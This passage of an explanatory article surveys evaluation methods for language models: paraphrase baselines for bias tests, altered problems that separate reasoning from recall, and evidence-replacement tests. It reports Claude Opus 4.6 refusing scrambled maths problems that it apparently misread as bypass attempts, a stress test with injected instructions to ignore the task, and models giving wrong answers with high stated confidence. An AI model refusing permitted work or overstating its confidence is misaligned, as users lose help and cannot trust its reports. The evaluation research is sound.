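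The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the target edit does. When the researchers paraphrased 5% of the tokens in 100 patient stories, Llama 3.1 8B's advice on whether the patient could manage at home changed in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a target edit that rewrites the whole story with a one-word paraphrase could create a false one. For each target edit, GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the edit's.

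### Measuring the excess over a paraphrase

The simplest measure of change is the flip rate:

flip rate = (number of items on which the answer changes) / N

An evaluator calculates the measure once for the target edits and once for the paraphrases, then compares the two. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to see whether chance could explain the difference. They draw N items from the original N, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. They do this 1,000 times and count how often the target edits' excess over the paraphrases disappears. Each item keeps its own target edit and paraphrase, so differences between easy and hard items do not add noise.

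Flip rates miss any change that doesn't alter the final answer. If a gender swap lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes". The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) captures such shifts by comparing the full probability distributions. With P for the distribution before the edit, Q for the distribution after it and M for their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

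where the sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The shift from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021.

Each item i then has two divergences, one for the target edit and one for the paraphrase, and the quantity of interest is the difference between them:

Dᵢ = JSD(Pᵢ, Pᵢ after target edit) − JSD(Pᵢ, Pᵢ after paraphrase)

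If a paraphrase of the same story lowered the probability of "yes" only to 0.90, its JSD would be 0.007 and D would be 0.014. A paired t-test divides the mean of D across items by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of D divided by √N. A large positive result means the target edit moves the model's answers more than a paraphrase of the same size does.

In simulations, tests on individual divergences were much better at detecting real effects than tests on flip rates. The gap was largest when nearly all the answers were the same, because small shifts in probability then rarely change an answer. However, the calculation suits short answers from a fixed list. Without token probabilities, an evaluator also has to estimate the distributions by repeated sampling, which takes more computation and adds noise.

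JSD doesn't show the direction of a change. If the evaluator suspects a particular bias, regression is more useful. Take a model that has to decide whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse, and measure its preference for "professor" in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Let cᵢ be the log-odds after a gender swap minus the log-odds after a paraphrase. Set dᵢ to +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The model to fit is

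cᵢ = β dᵢ + error

and the estimate of β is the average of dᵢcᵢ. Without the signs, a bias against women could cancel out, because swaps to female would lower the preference for "professor" and swaps to male would raise it.

### What changed when researchers added a baseline

Yang and colleagues first tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. They tested two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

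| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after a gender swap | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Answers changed after a matched paraphrase | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Difference | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| p-value of the difference | 0.27 | 0.04 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the gender swap had no more effect than rewording. For the smaller model, the apparent gender effect of 14.9% was almost the same as the effect of rewording. The larger model responded slightly more to gender than to rewording, but the difference was 1.4 points, far less than the 7.4% an evaluator without a baseline would have reported.

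They then revisited *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a study of medical advice by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues. The original researchers edited patients' stories by swapping or removing gender, or by adding hedges such as "maybe" or colourful language such as "wow". Models and medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test, referral or other resource. The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to gender and style.

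It reached that conclusion mainly through mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original stories predict the answers to the edited ones. The researchers treated higher values as a sign of stability. But a model that answers "yes" every time has a mutual information of 0, although its answers never change. In the reanalysis, Llama 3.1 8B recommended extra resources for 99% of the unedited stories, so this measure could make the model look unstable even if no edit changed its answers.

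Most of the effects were no longer distinguishable from the effects of rewording when matched paraphrases were the baseline. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. They amount to two findings, one about managing at home and one about clinic visits. Neither model showed a significant effect of gender on any question.

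The comparison makes colourful language look somewhat more influential than it is. Adding hedges or colourful language often changed more than half of a story's text, and GPT-5.2 could rarely produce a paraphrase that changed as much. The paraphrases that missed their target all changed too little. Nearly all the gender edits had a paraphrase that changed a similar amount of text, so this problem does not explain their null results.

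Another baseline is to repeat the unchanged prompt, since models often vary their answers to the same question. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than this random variation. Only 2 of those 14 also showed a significant effect when compared with the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2, but repeated sampling alone does not control for wording.

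The reanalysis undermines the claim that these models respond specifically to gender. It does not refute the broader claim that models are less stable than clinicians, because it had no human participants. A clinician might ignore both the gender swap and the paraphrase, while a model responds to both.

A method that rejects so many effects might be too strict, so the researchers checked it on a question where gender had to matter, "Is this patient male?" After a gender swap, the two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase. When they instead made the patient one year older, four of the five measures showed no significant effect for the smaller model, and the fifth had a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

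The method also detected a subtler bias in tests on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. With Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but β was about −0.5, meaning that changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. That shift would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%, but a 99.3% probability only to 98.9%. Few answers changed because most of the biographies were clear cases, but the bias could matter much more for people whose biographies are ambiguous.

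### What a null result leaves open

A non-significant result does not show that a model is invariant. For the smaller model on MedQA, the p-value of 0.27 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points for the excess flip rate. The result is therefore compatible with no gender effect, but also with one larger than the 1.4 points found in the bigger model. The MedPerturb reanalysis had only 100 stories, so it could have missed an even larger effect.

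An evaluator who wants to claim invariance should decide in advance how large an effect is acceptable, such as 1 point, and collect enough items to show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A positive control, such as the question about whether the patient is male, is also useful because a bug that left the edits out of the prompts would look like perfect invariance.

The baseline can hide an effect. A paraphrase of a medical story may shift its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, which gives the model a good reason to change its answer. Such changes raise the baseline, so a real effect of gender must be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their null results as effects they could not distinguish from paraphrasing, not as proof of no effect.

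Comparing only the sizes of changes can also miss a consistent bias. Suppose each paraphrase moves a model's log-odds of "yes" by one unit, up in half the cases and down in the other half, while changing a person's race raises them by one unit every time. A test based on JSD may find no difference because the changes are about equally large, yet the model favours one race in every case.

This matters for the results on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable answer from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the paraphrase baseline. But those tests measured the size of the changes and ignored their direction, and an average shift of one unit could be a systematic preference even if paraphrases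 cause individual changes just as large. Settling the question would require a test of the average signed shift.

### Instability as a fault in itself

The baseline shows whether a gender swap has an effect beyond that of rewording, but a high flip rate is a problem whatever its cause. If a diagnosis changes in 14% of cases after a rewording, a patient's treatment may depend on how she phrased her message. Reporting only the excess over the baseline would hide this problem.

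Suppose one model changes 5% of its answers after a gender swap and 2% after a paraphrase, while another changes 15% and 14%. The gap between the two rates is smaller for the second model, at 1 point compared with 3, but its advice is far less stable, so evaluators should report both rates. The first model may need work on gender bias. The second needs to become more stable before anyone can tell whether it has a gender bias.

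*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the MedPerturb team, tested stability again by comparing five models with ten physicians. It used the physicians' majority verdict on the unedited story as the right answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on unedited stories (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the patient used colourful language.

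The edits might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all the edits, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is not a fair comparison because the selection removed cases where their majority verdict had changed. The results give some reason to think that the models were responding to changes that should not have affected the advice. The analysis compares the models with physicians but does not compare these edits with plain paraphrases, so it is better evidence of instability than of a specific response to gender or tone.

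### Which features ought to matter?

The examples so far depend on the evaluator knowing which edits should change the answer. Gender usually doesn't affect how to treat a cut finger. But a 30-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition that a man cannot have. A model that gave the same advice to a man and a woman with this symptom would be wrong. Statistics can show that a model's answers change more with gender than with wording, but not whether they should.

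One approach is to use expert behaviour as the standard, as Gourabathina and colleagues did by keeping cases where the physicians' verdict was stable. This avoids debating each feature, but it carries over any mistakes the experts share. If doctors took women's chest pain less seriously than men's, a model that treated both equally would appear wrong. A stable yes-or-no verdict also does not prove that two stories are medically equivalent, since one may suggest a more urgent visit than the other.

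Another approach is to write down the expected relationship for each pair before testing the model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender.

| Label | Expected behaviour | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
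| Dependent | Use the information where it is relevant | Notable female or male film-makers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the change makes one version factually impossible, calls for a different list of people or alters a health risk. Whoever assigns this label must name the specific content that should differ, so that they can't excuse a stereotype with a vague appeal to relevance.

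GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that the policy contains contestable value judgements, so they chose not to release their scoring rubrics. An evaluator can reduce the effect of such disputes by fixing the labels before seeing any outputs and not counting disputed pairs towards the pass mark. The agnostic label helps with this, but overusing it could also hide difficult cases.

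For invariant pairs, Demir and colleagues do not require identical wording. If x and x′ are the two prompts and H is the substance of a response, including its recommendations, assumptions and tone, the requirement is

P(H = h | x) ≈ P(H = h | x′) for every h

A response may therefore use a different name or pronoun, as long as the advice and its tone are equally likely under both prompts. Dependent pairs have no similar formula, because a good answer can differ in many ways.

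The researchers used these labels to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from another model that scored the quality of responses. In 69.0% of comparisons, this reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and in 73.8% it scored the response higher for a man than for a woman. Ordinary training with these rewards made the responses more helpful but increased the differences between groups.

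The researchers then trained the model on both invariant and dependent pairs, adding a reward for consistency only on the invariant ones. The model's responses became more consistent on invariant pairs than under ordinary training, and remained about as good on dependent pairs as before training. But the gap between groups on DiscrimEval grew as much as it did under ordinary training, and the method that did best on invariant pairs did worse on multiple-choice questions where the right answer required treating groups differently.

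Tests that ask a model to choose from a list may also miss differences that appear in longer answers. One training method gave good results on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but the resulting model still described the same job differently for men and women. Asked about a male change-management executive, it listed tasks such as managing risk and measuring performance. For a female executive, it added that she should be a champion of gender inclusion.

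Detecting such differences requires a grader that can judge substance and tone. Demir and colleagues used three LLM judges, each of which saw one response at a time and had to imagine the same prompt with the other race or gender. On invariant pairs, the judges' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.26, partly because most scores were near the maximum. The researchers averaged over many responses to reduce the noise, but this does not remove a bias that the judges share. Before relying on such scores, an evaluator would need to check the judges against people who had read both responses side by side.

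## Altered problems that separate reasoning from recall

Paired edits can also help show whether a model works out an answer or remembers it. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for contamination, but they can alter the test problems. They can change a problem's numbers, story, format or rules while keeping the skill it requires, so that remembering the original helps less. If accuracy then falls, part of the original score may have come from recall.

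### One problem, three kinds of edit

Suppose a bakery sells 27 rolls in the morning and 62 in the afternoon, and the question is how many it sold that day. The answer is 89. An evaluator could alter the problem in three ways:

- Keep the answer. A library lends 27 books on Monday and 62 on Tuesday, and the total is still 89.
- Change the answer. The bakery sells 28 rolls in the morning, so the total is 90.
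- Change the rules. The numbers look the same, but the problem states that they are in base 9, which counts in nines instead of tens. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes exactly one nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes one nine again, so the total is 100.

| How the model answers | New story | 28 instead of 27 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers "89" for this problem | 89, if it recognises the problem | 89 (wrong) | 89 (wrong) |
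| Can add, but only in base 10 | 89 | 90 | 89 (wrong) |
| Can add in any base | 89 | 90 | 100 |

Changing only a problem's story is a weak test of memory, because a model that still recognises the problem can repeat the old answer and be right. Changing a number is a better test, especially alongside a paraphrase. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes both changes to problems that a model can solve without writing out any reasoning. If the model answers the paraphrase correctly but repeats the old answer after one number changes, it probably recalled the answer.

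Researchers often call problems with changed rules counterfactual tasks. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that these are simpler than counterfactual questions in the strict causal sense, where the solver must first infer something the problem leaves unstated. For example, suppose a bakery sold 89 items, of which 27 were rolls and the rest were cakes. How many items would it have sold if it had sold 28 rolls? The solver has to infer that there were 62 cakes before changing the number of rolls. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the simpler word problems but only 68.6% of the strictly counterfactual ones.

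### The early findings

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed rules. All four usually did worse than under the normal rules, though mostly better than chance. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, changed rule |
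|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program will output | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance with the swapped pieces. It might have misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers also set an easier task that depended on it. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. It had mostly understood the rule but could not apply it reliably to sums. Claude scored only 47.5% on this check, so its near-zero accuracy on base-9 sums is weaker evidence about its ability to add.

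Changed rules may also make a task harder. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. But without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Familiarity is a more likely cause of this gap than difficulty, because the sums are about equally hard and base 8 is more common in computing.

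GPT-4 recovered much of the lost accuracy in base 9 when the prompt included 16 worked examples, rising from 38.6% to 88.4%. A model that could only recite base-10 sums would not have improved like this. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar loss in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the problems contained rules that contradicted real-world knowledge, one model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

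In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the details of problems without changing the rules. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and set constraints such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models. In other versions, they added conditions that made the problem longer, or a detail irrelevant to the answer.

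| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on new versions.

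The drops in the second column are weak evidence for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them statistically significant, but only by treating the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), which used the paper as a case study, that the original score is itself an estimate. At 87% on 100 questions, its margin of error is about 7 points, nearly as large as Gemma2-9b-it's 8-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

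The losses from irrelevant details are too large to dismiss in this way. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The subtraction used the new detail, so they had not recalled an old answer, but they may have recalled a type of solution, since most details in school problems matter. A person might also assume that the detail mattered, but some of the errors are harder to excuse. Another question gave today's prices and mentioned that last year's were 10% lower, and o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices.

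### How newer models do

Changing the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference to the better models. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered GPT-5's score by 1.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.9. The researchers also made a more thorough change, rewriting the story and its facts but keeping the calculation and the answer, so that a problem about a spreading plague, for example, became one about a spreading rumour. The table gives the average drop in score across 14 model configurations.

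| Change to the GSM8K questions | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 points |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 points |
| New story, same calculation | 4.0 points |
| New numbers and a new story | 8.3 points |
| GSM-Plus, a mixture of rewordings, distractions and changed calculations | 5.4 points |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 points |

These figures partly reflect how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They tested each candidate on three other models and discarded many that all three answered correctly, as probably too easy. The remaining set therefore overrepresents questions that some models find tricky. With the strictest version of this filter, the relative loss on combined edits averaged about 28%.

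Models differed more from one another on harder mathematics problems in strange formats. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They applied 13 reversible changes to the text, such as reversing the word order, alternating the words of two problems, or writing the problem up and down the columns of a grid. For all but the simplest change, the prompt explained how to recover the original text.

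GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Counting these refusals as wrong answers would make Claude Opus 4.6 look as weak at mathematics as Nemotron-7B, but there is no evidence here that it is.

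Leading models remain vulnerable to some changes in the text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points. Unlike the reversible changes, these errors come without instructions for undoing them and may destroy information.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, varied the strength of the changes as well as their type. The study began with the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic and produced 4,473 altered versions in seven families, each with five levels. Six families preserve the answer. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so a model should point out the problem instead of giving a number. The main measure gives more weight to versions in which more of the text changed:

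stability = Σ cᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Here cᵢ is the score for response i, from 0 to 1, and dᵢ is the share of the text that changed.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the unaltered questions | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Stability: paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
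| New layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Longer text | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
| Unanswerable question | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

Golsefid also recorded the first level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline. With irrelevant sentences added, GPT-4o-mini fell below that threshold at the mildest level, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. All four models fell below it when given conflicting instructions, such as a line telling them to ignore the task.

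The models scored 0.92 to 0.95 on unanswerable questions that lacked essential information. This is some evidence against pure recall, because a model that recognised the problem could have supplied the remembered answer without the missing number. On unanswerable questions with an impossible premise, three of the four models scored only 0.07 or 0.08 and usually carried on with the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, judged these responses, and Golsefid had not yet checked its verdicts against human labels.

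Altering an olympiad problem can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy on it. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) wrote templates for such problems and report that rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, while harmless typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

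### Why might accuracy fall?

A drop in accuracy has at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model remembered the original answers | Count how many wrong answers match the original answer, and repeat the test on problems that nobody has published |
| The new versions are harder | Have people who have seen neither version attempt both |
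| The model cannot read the new format | Ask it to restore the original text, or set an easy task in the same format |
| The model refused or ran out of room | Count refusals and unfinished answers separately |
| The new answer key is wrong | Recalculate the answers with a program and have people solve a sample |

Singh and colleagues found direct signs that models were recalling answers while checking their questions. Some faulty rewrites had accidentally changed the numbers, yet models still gave the answer to the original problem. When the researchers applied their method to other benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 5% on one from 2022 but did not fall on one from November 2025, which was less likely to be in the models' training data. This pattern is consistent with recall, though the two benchmarks test different skills.

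However, some of their rewrites were harder than the originals. In one pair, a shopper spends all but $11 of her $1,100 in the first version and ends up with 1% of her money in the second. The answer is the same, but the second version needs an extra calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues' new numbers produced more three-digit answers than the originals. To address this, they showed that Gemma2-9B was nearly perfect at isolated additions with answers of up to four digits. But a word problem may need several calculations, so small error rates can add up.

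Difficulty reading the text probably explains much of the drop in accuracy on scrambled AIME problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Golikov and colleagues told models to decode the text before solving the problem but marked only the final answer, so it is unclear from their accuracy figures whether a model failed at decoding or at solving. Marking the decoded text as well would help distinguish the two.

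They tried to avoid this by giving models several ordinary problems in a row and marking only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on the last problem than when it came alone, so long earlier working can reduce accuracy even without unusual formatting. A limit on output length can also reduce accuracy. The researchers counted answers cut off at the limit as failures. On one type of grid, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average, close to the limit of about 32,000, and got nothing right.

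Leaving out refusals can introduce its own bias. If a model refuses the most scrambled problems and answers the rest, its accuracy on attempted problems will look too good. A fairer comparison uses only the problems the model attempted, in both their original and altered forms, and includes the refusal rate with the result.

To verify their answer keys, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template gave the original answer when they put the original numbers back. They also read ten new versions of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right. Two people checked every question in *GSM-SEM*. Such checks matter most when the drop in accuracy is small, because errors in 2% of the new answers could account for most of a 2.4-point drop.

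### Why the absence of a drop proves little

When an edit preserves the answer, a model may be just as able to answer from memory. GPT-5.4 could have unscrambled an AIME problem, recognised it and recalled the published answer. Recall could also work on six of Golsefid's seven families, so o4-mini's high stability shows that it tolerates changes in the text but doesn't show that it solves the problems without recalling the answers.

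Changing the answer removes this possibility, but a capable model can still hide how much it remembers. Let m be the share of original problems whose answers a model remembers, and a its accuracy when it has to work them out. If the remembered problems are otherwise typical and the new versions are equally hard, then

original accuracy = m + (1 − m)a

altered accuracy = a

drop = m(1 − a)

A model that remembers half the answers (m = 0.5) will lose 30 points on the altered problems if its accuracy without recall, a, is 0.4, but only 2.5 points if a is 0.95. A small drop therefore shows that the model can solve the problems without remembered answers, but it doesn't show that the model did so on the original test. That is enough for many purposes, since a user with a new problem cares about a and not m.

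The altered problems may also have been in the training data. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, and a developer could train a model on thousands of questions like them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that nobody can establish that such variants were absent from a model's training, and that a set built from 100 templates is too small to settle whether familiarity matters. Generating more versions of each template doesn't solve this. With k templates and n versions of each, the variance of the average drop is approximately

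B/k + W/(kn)

where B is the variance of the true drop between templates and W is the random variation between versions of the same template. A larger n shrinks only the second term. If the true drop has a standard deviation of 25 points across templates, 100 templates leave a margin of error of about 5 points even with unlimited versions.

Unpublished problems are a stronger test, and they will make up half the problems in Štefánik and colleagues' challenge. Contestants have to predict from a model's internal activity whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after the problem is altered. In early trials, two starter programs predicted this correctly 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

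Open problems separate reasoning from recall better than altered problems do, because no answer exists to remember. The nine conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled in Khaitan and colleagues' study are better evidence of reasoning than any score on reworded school problems. The model may still have relied on methods learned from published proofs, as mathematicians do.

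## Changing the evidence, the framing and the stated reasons

Language models often answer from documents supplied with the question, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's accounts. To find out whether a model used the documents, an evaluator has to alter them, because altering the question does not show this. The same method works on what the prompt says about the task's purpose and on the reasons given for an answer.

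### Did the answer come from the document?

Suppose a hospital gives a model its guideline on a painkiller and asks for the highest daily dose. The limit is 4 grams in both the guideline and most textbooks, so an answer of "4 grams" may come from the guideline or from textbooks in the model's training data.

| Change to the guideline | A model that reads it | A model that relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
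| None | 4 grams | 4 grams |
| Removed | Reports that it is missing, or answers with lower confidence | 4 grams, with the same confidence |
| Figure replaced with 3 grams | 3 grams | 4 grams |
| Buried among 200 other documents | 4 grams, if it finds the guideline | 4 grams |

Replacing the figure is the clearest test because it is the only change that should alter the answer. As with any target edit, the evaluator also needs a baseline edit, such as rewording the guideline. The new figure has to be plausible, because a model would be right not to repeat a dose of 400 grams.

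Burying the guideline instead tests how well a model searches, so a model that reads carefully but searches badly may fail. A model that relies on memory passes easily because it doesn't need to find the document.

Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx ran a small replacement test alongside the audit in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Two models had to read values from charts that contradicted the real figures, and both nearly always used the evidence when it was shown to them directly. Qwen3.8-Max answered from memory in none of 29 usable cases, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 2 of 31.

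### What happened when the evidence was buried

The main part of the audit tested whether models could find the evidence. Sánchez wrote finance and insurance documents and 41 questions about them, each designed to need two to five linked look-ups. For example, to say whether a fund could buy a certain kind of bond, a model had to find which version of the fund's rules applied on a given date, then find the relevant clause.

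In the clean condition, the model received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the buried condition it received the whole collection. Six models used search tools to attempt every question three times in each condition. Each had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it relied on.

| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, buried |
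|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 92.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 95.6% | 94.5% |

Every model became less confident when the evidence was buried, but confidence fell less than accuracy did, so overconfidence grew. Of the wrong answers with a stated confidence, 72% had a confidence of 80 or more. The confidence averages exclude 14 answers in the buried condition that had no stated confidence, all of them wrong.

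The six models gave only 25 buried answers with a confidence below 60, and just one of those was right. A user could safely have discarded all 25, but most of the mistakes would have remained.

Models also differed in what they did when they could not find the evidence. Claude Fable 5 kept searching until its budget ran out in 55% of buried attempts, and the test then forced it to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 20%. The other four almost always answered without being forced, and made more mistakes when they did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unforced wrong answers rose from 14.8% of all its attempts to 32.5%, while Fable 5's fell from 10.6% to 5.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 87.8% of its unforced buried answers but only 44.0% of its forced ones. Running out of search budget was a much better warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would be wrong than its stated confidence, which was at least 90 in 118 of 123 answers.

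The drops in accuracy are less certain than they appear in the table. A later check found that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Without them, the drop was clearly distinguishable from chance for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max (13.7 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (17.9 points). The grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". One faulty answer key required a detail that the question had not asked for, and only three of the six models supplied it. Under a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%, so the models still made confident mistakes, but the original rate is unreliable.

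A model that answers wrongly in the buried condition may have missed the document, misread it, or combined the facts incorrectly, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Each fault has a different remedy, and Sánchez does not claim to know which was most common.

His remedy is a pointer from each claim to a specific passage that someone else can check, which he calls a receipt. This is stricter than a citation, which a model can attach to a statement that the cited page does not support. But a receipt shows only that the passage supports the claim, not that the model relied on it. In the painkiller example, a model could have memorized "4 grams" and then looked for a page that agrees. The receipt would be genuine, and only replacing the figure on the page would reveal that the page had no influence on the answer.

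### Evidence that can correct an answer

*Grounding Without Corrective Control*, an August 2026 philosophy paper by Brett Reynolds of Humber Polytechnic, offers a theory of why such influence matters. Reynolds starts from a debate about whether a language model's words refer to anything in the world. He argues that even if they do, it doesn't follow that the model can find and fix its own errors.

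In his terms, an output is *answerable* to a target to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and any documents, tools and human reviewers used for the task. For example, a laboratory instrument and a language model working from memory might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The statements mean the same thing, but a change in the sample would alter only the instrument's reading.

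A model working from memory may still benefit from corrections that people made before its training. If chemists corrected a textbook figure, for example, the model may have learned the corrected version. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It cannot help with mistakes or changes that arise later, such as a guideline revised last week. Handling these requires live answerability, a way for new information to reach the answer.

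Even a live route may not be enough to correct an error. Suppose the hospital has lowered its limit from 4 grams to 3, and the model's draft answer is still 4. Reynolds lists five features that a system needs for what he calls corrective control:

1. Target access. The new limit reaches the system.
2. Detectability. The system can register that the draft conflicts with the new limit.
3. Independence of the check. The check does not just repeat the error that produced the draft.
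4. Attribution. The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing, in this case the dose.
5. Effective uptake. The system can improve the answer in time for the change to matter.

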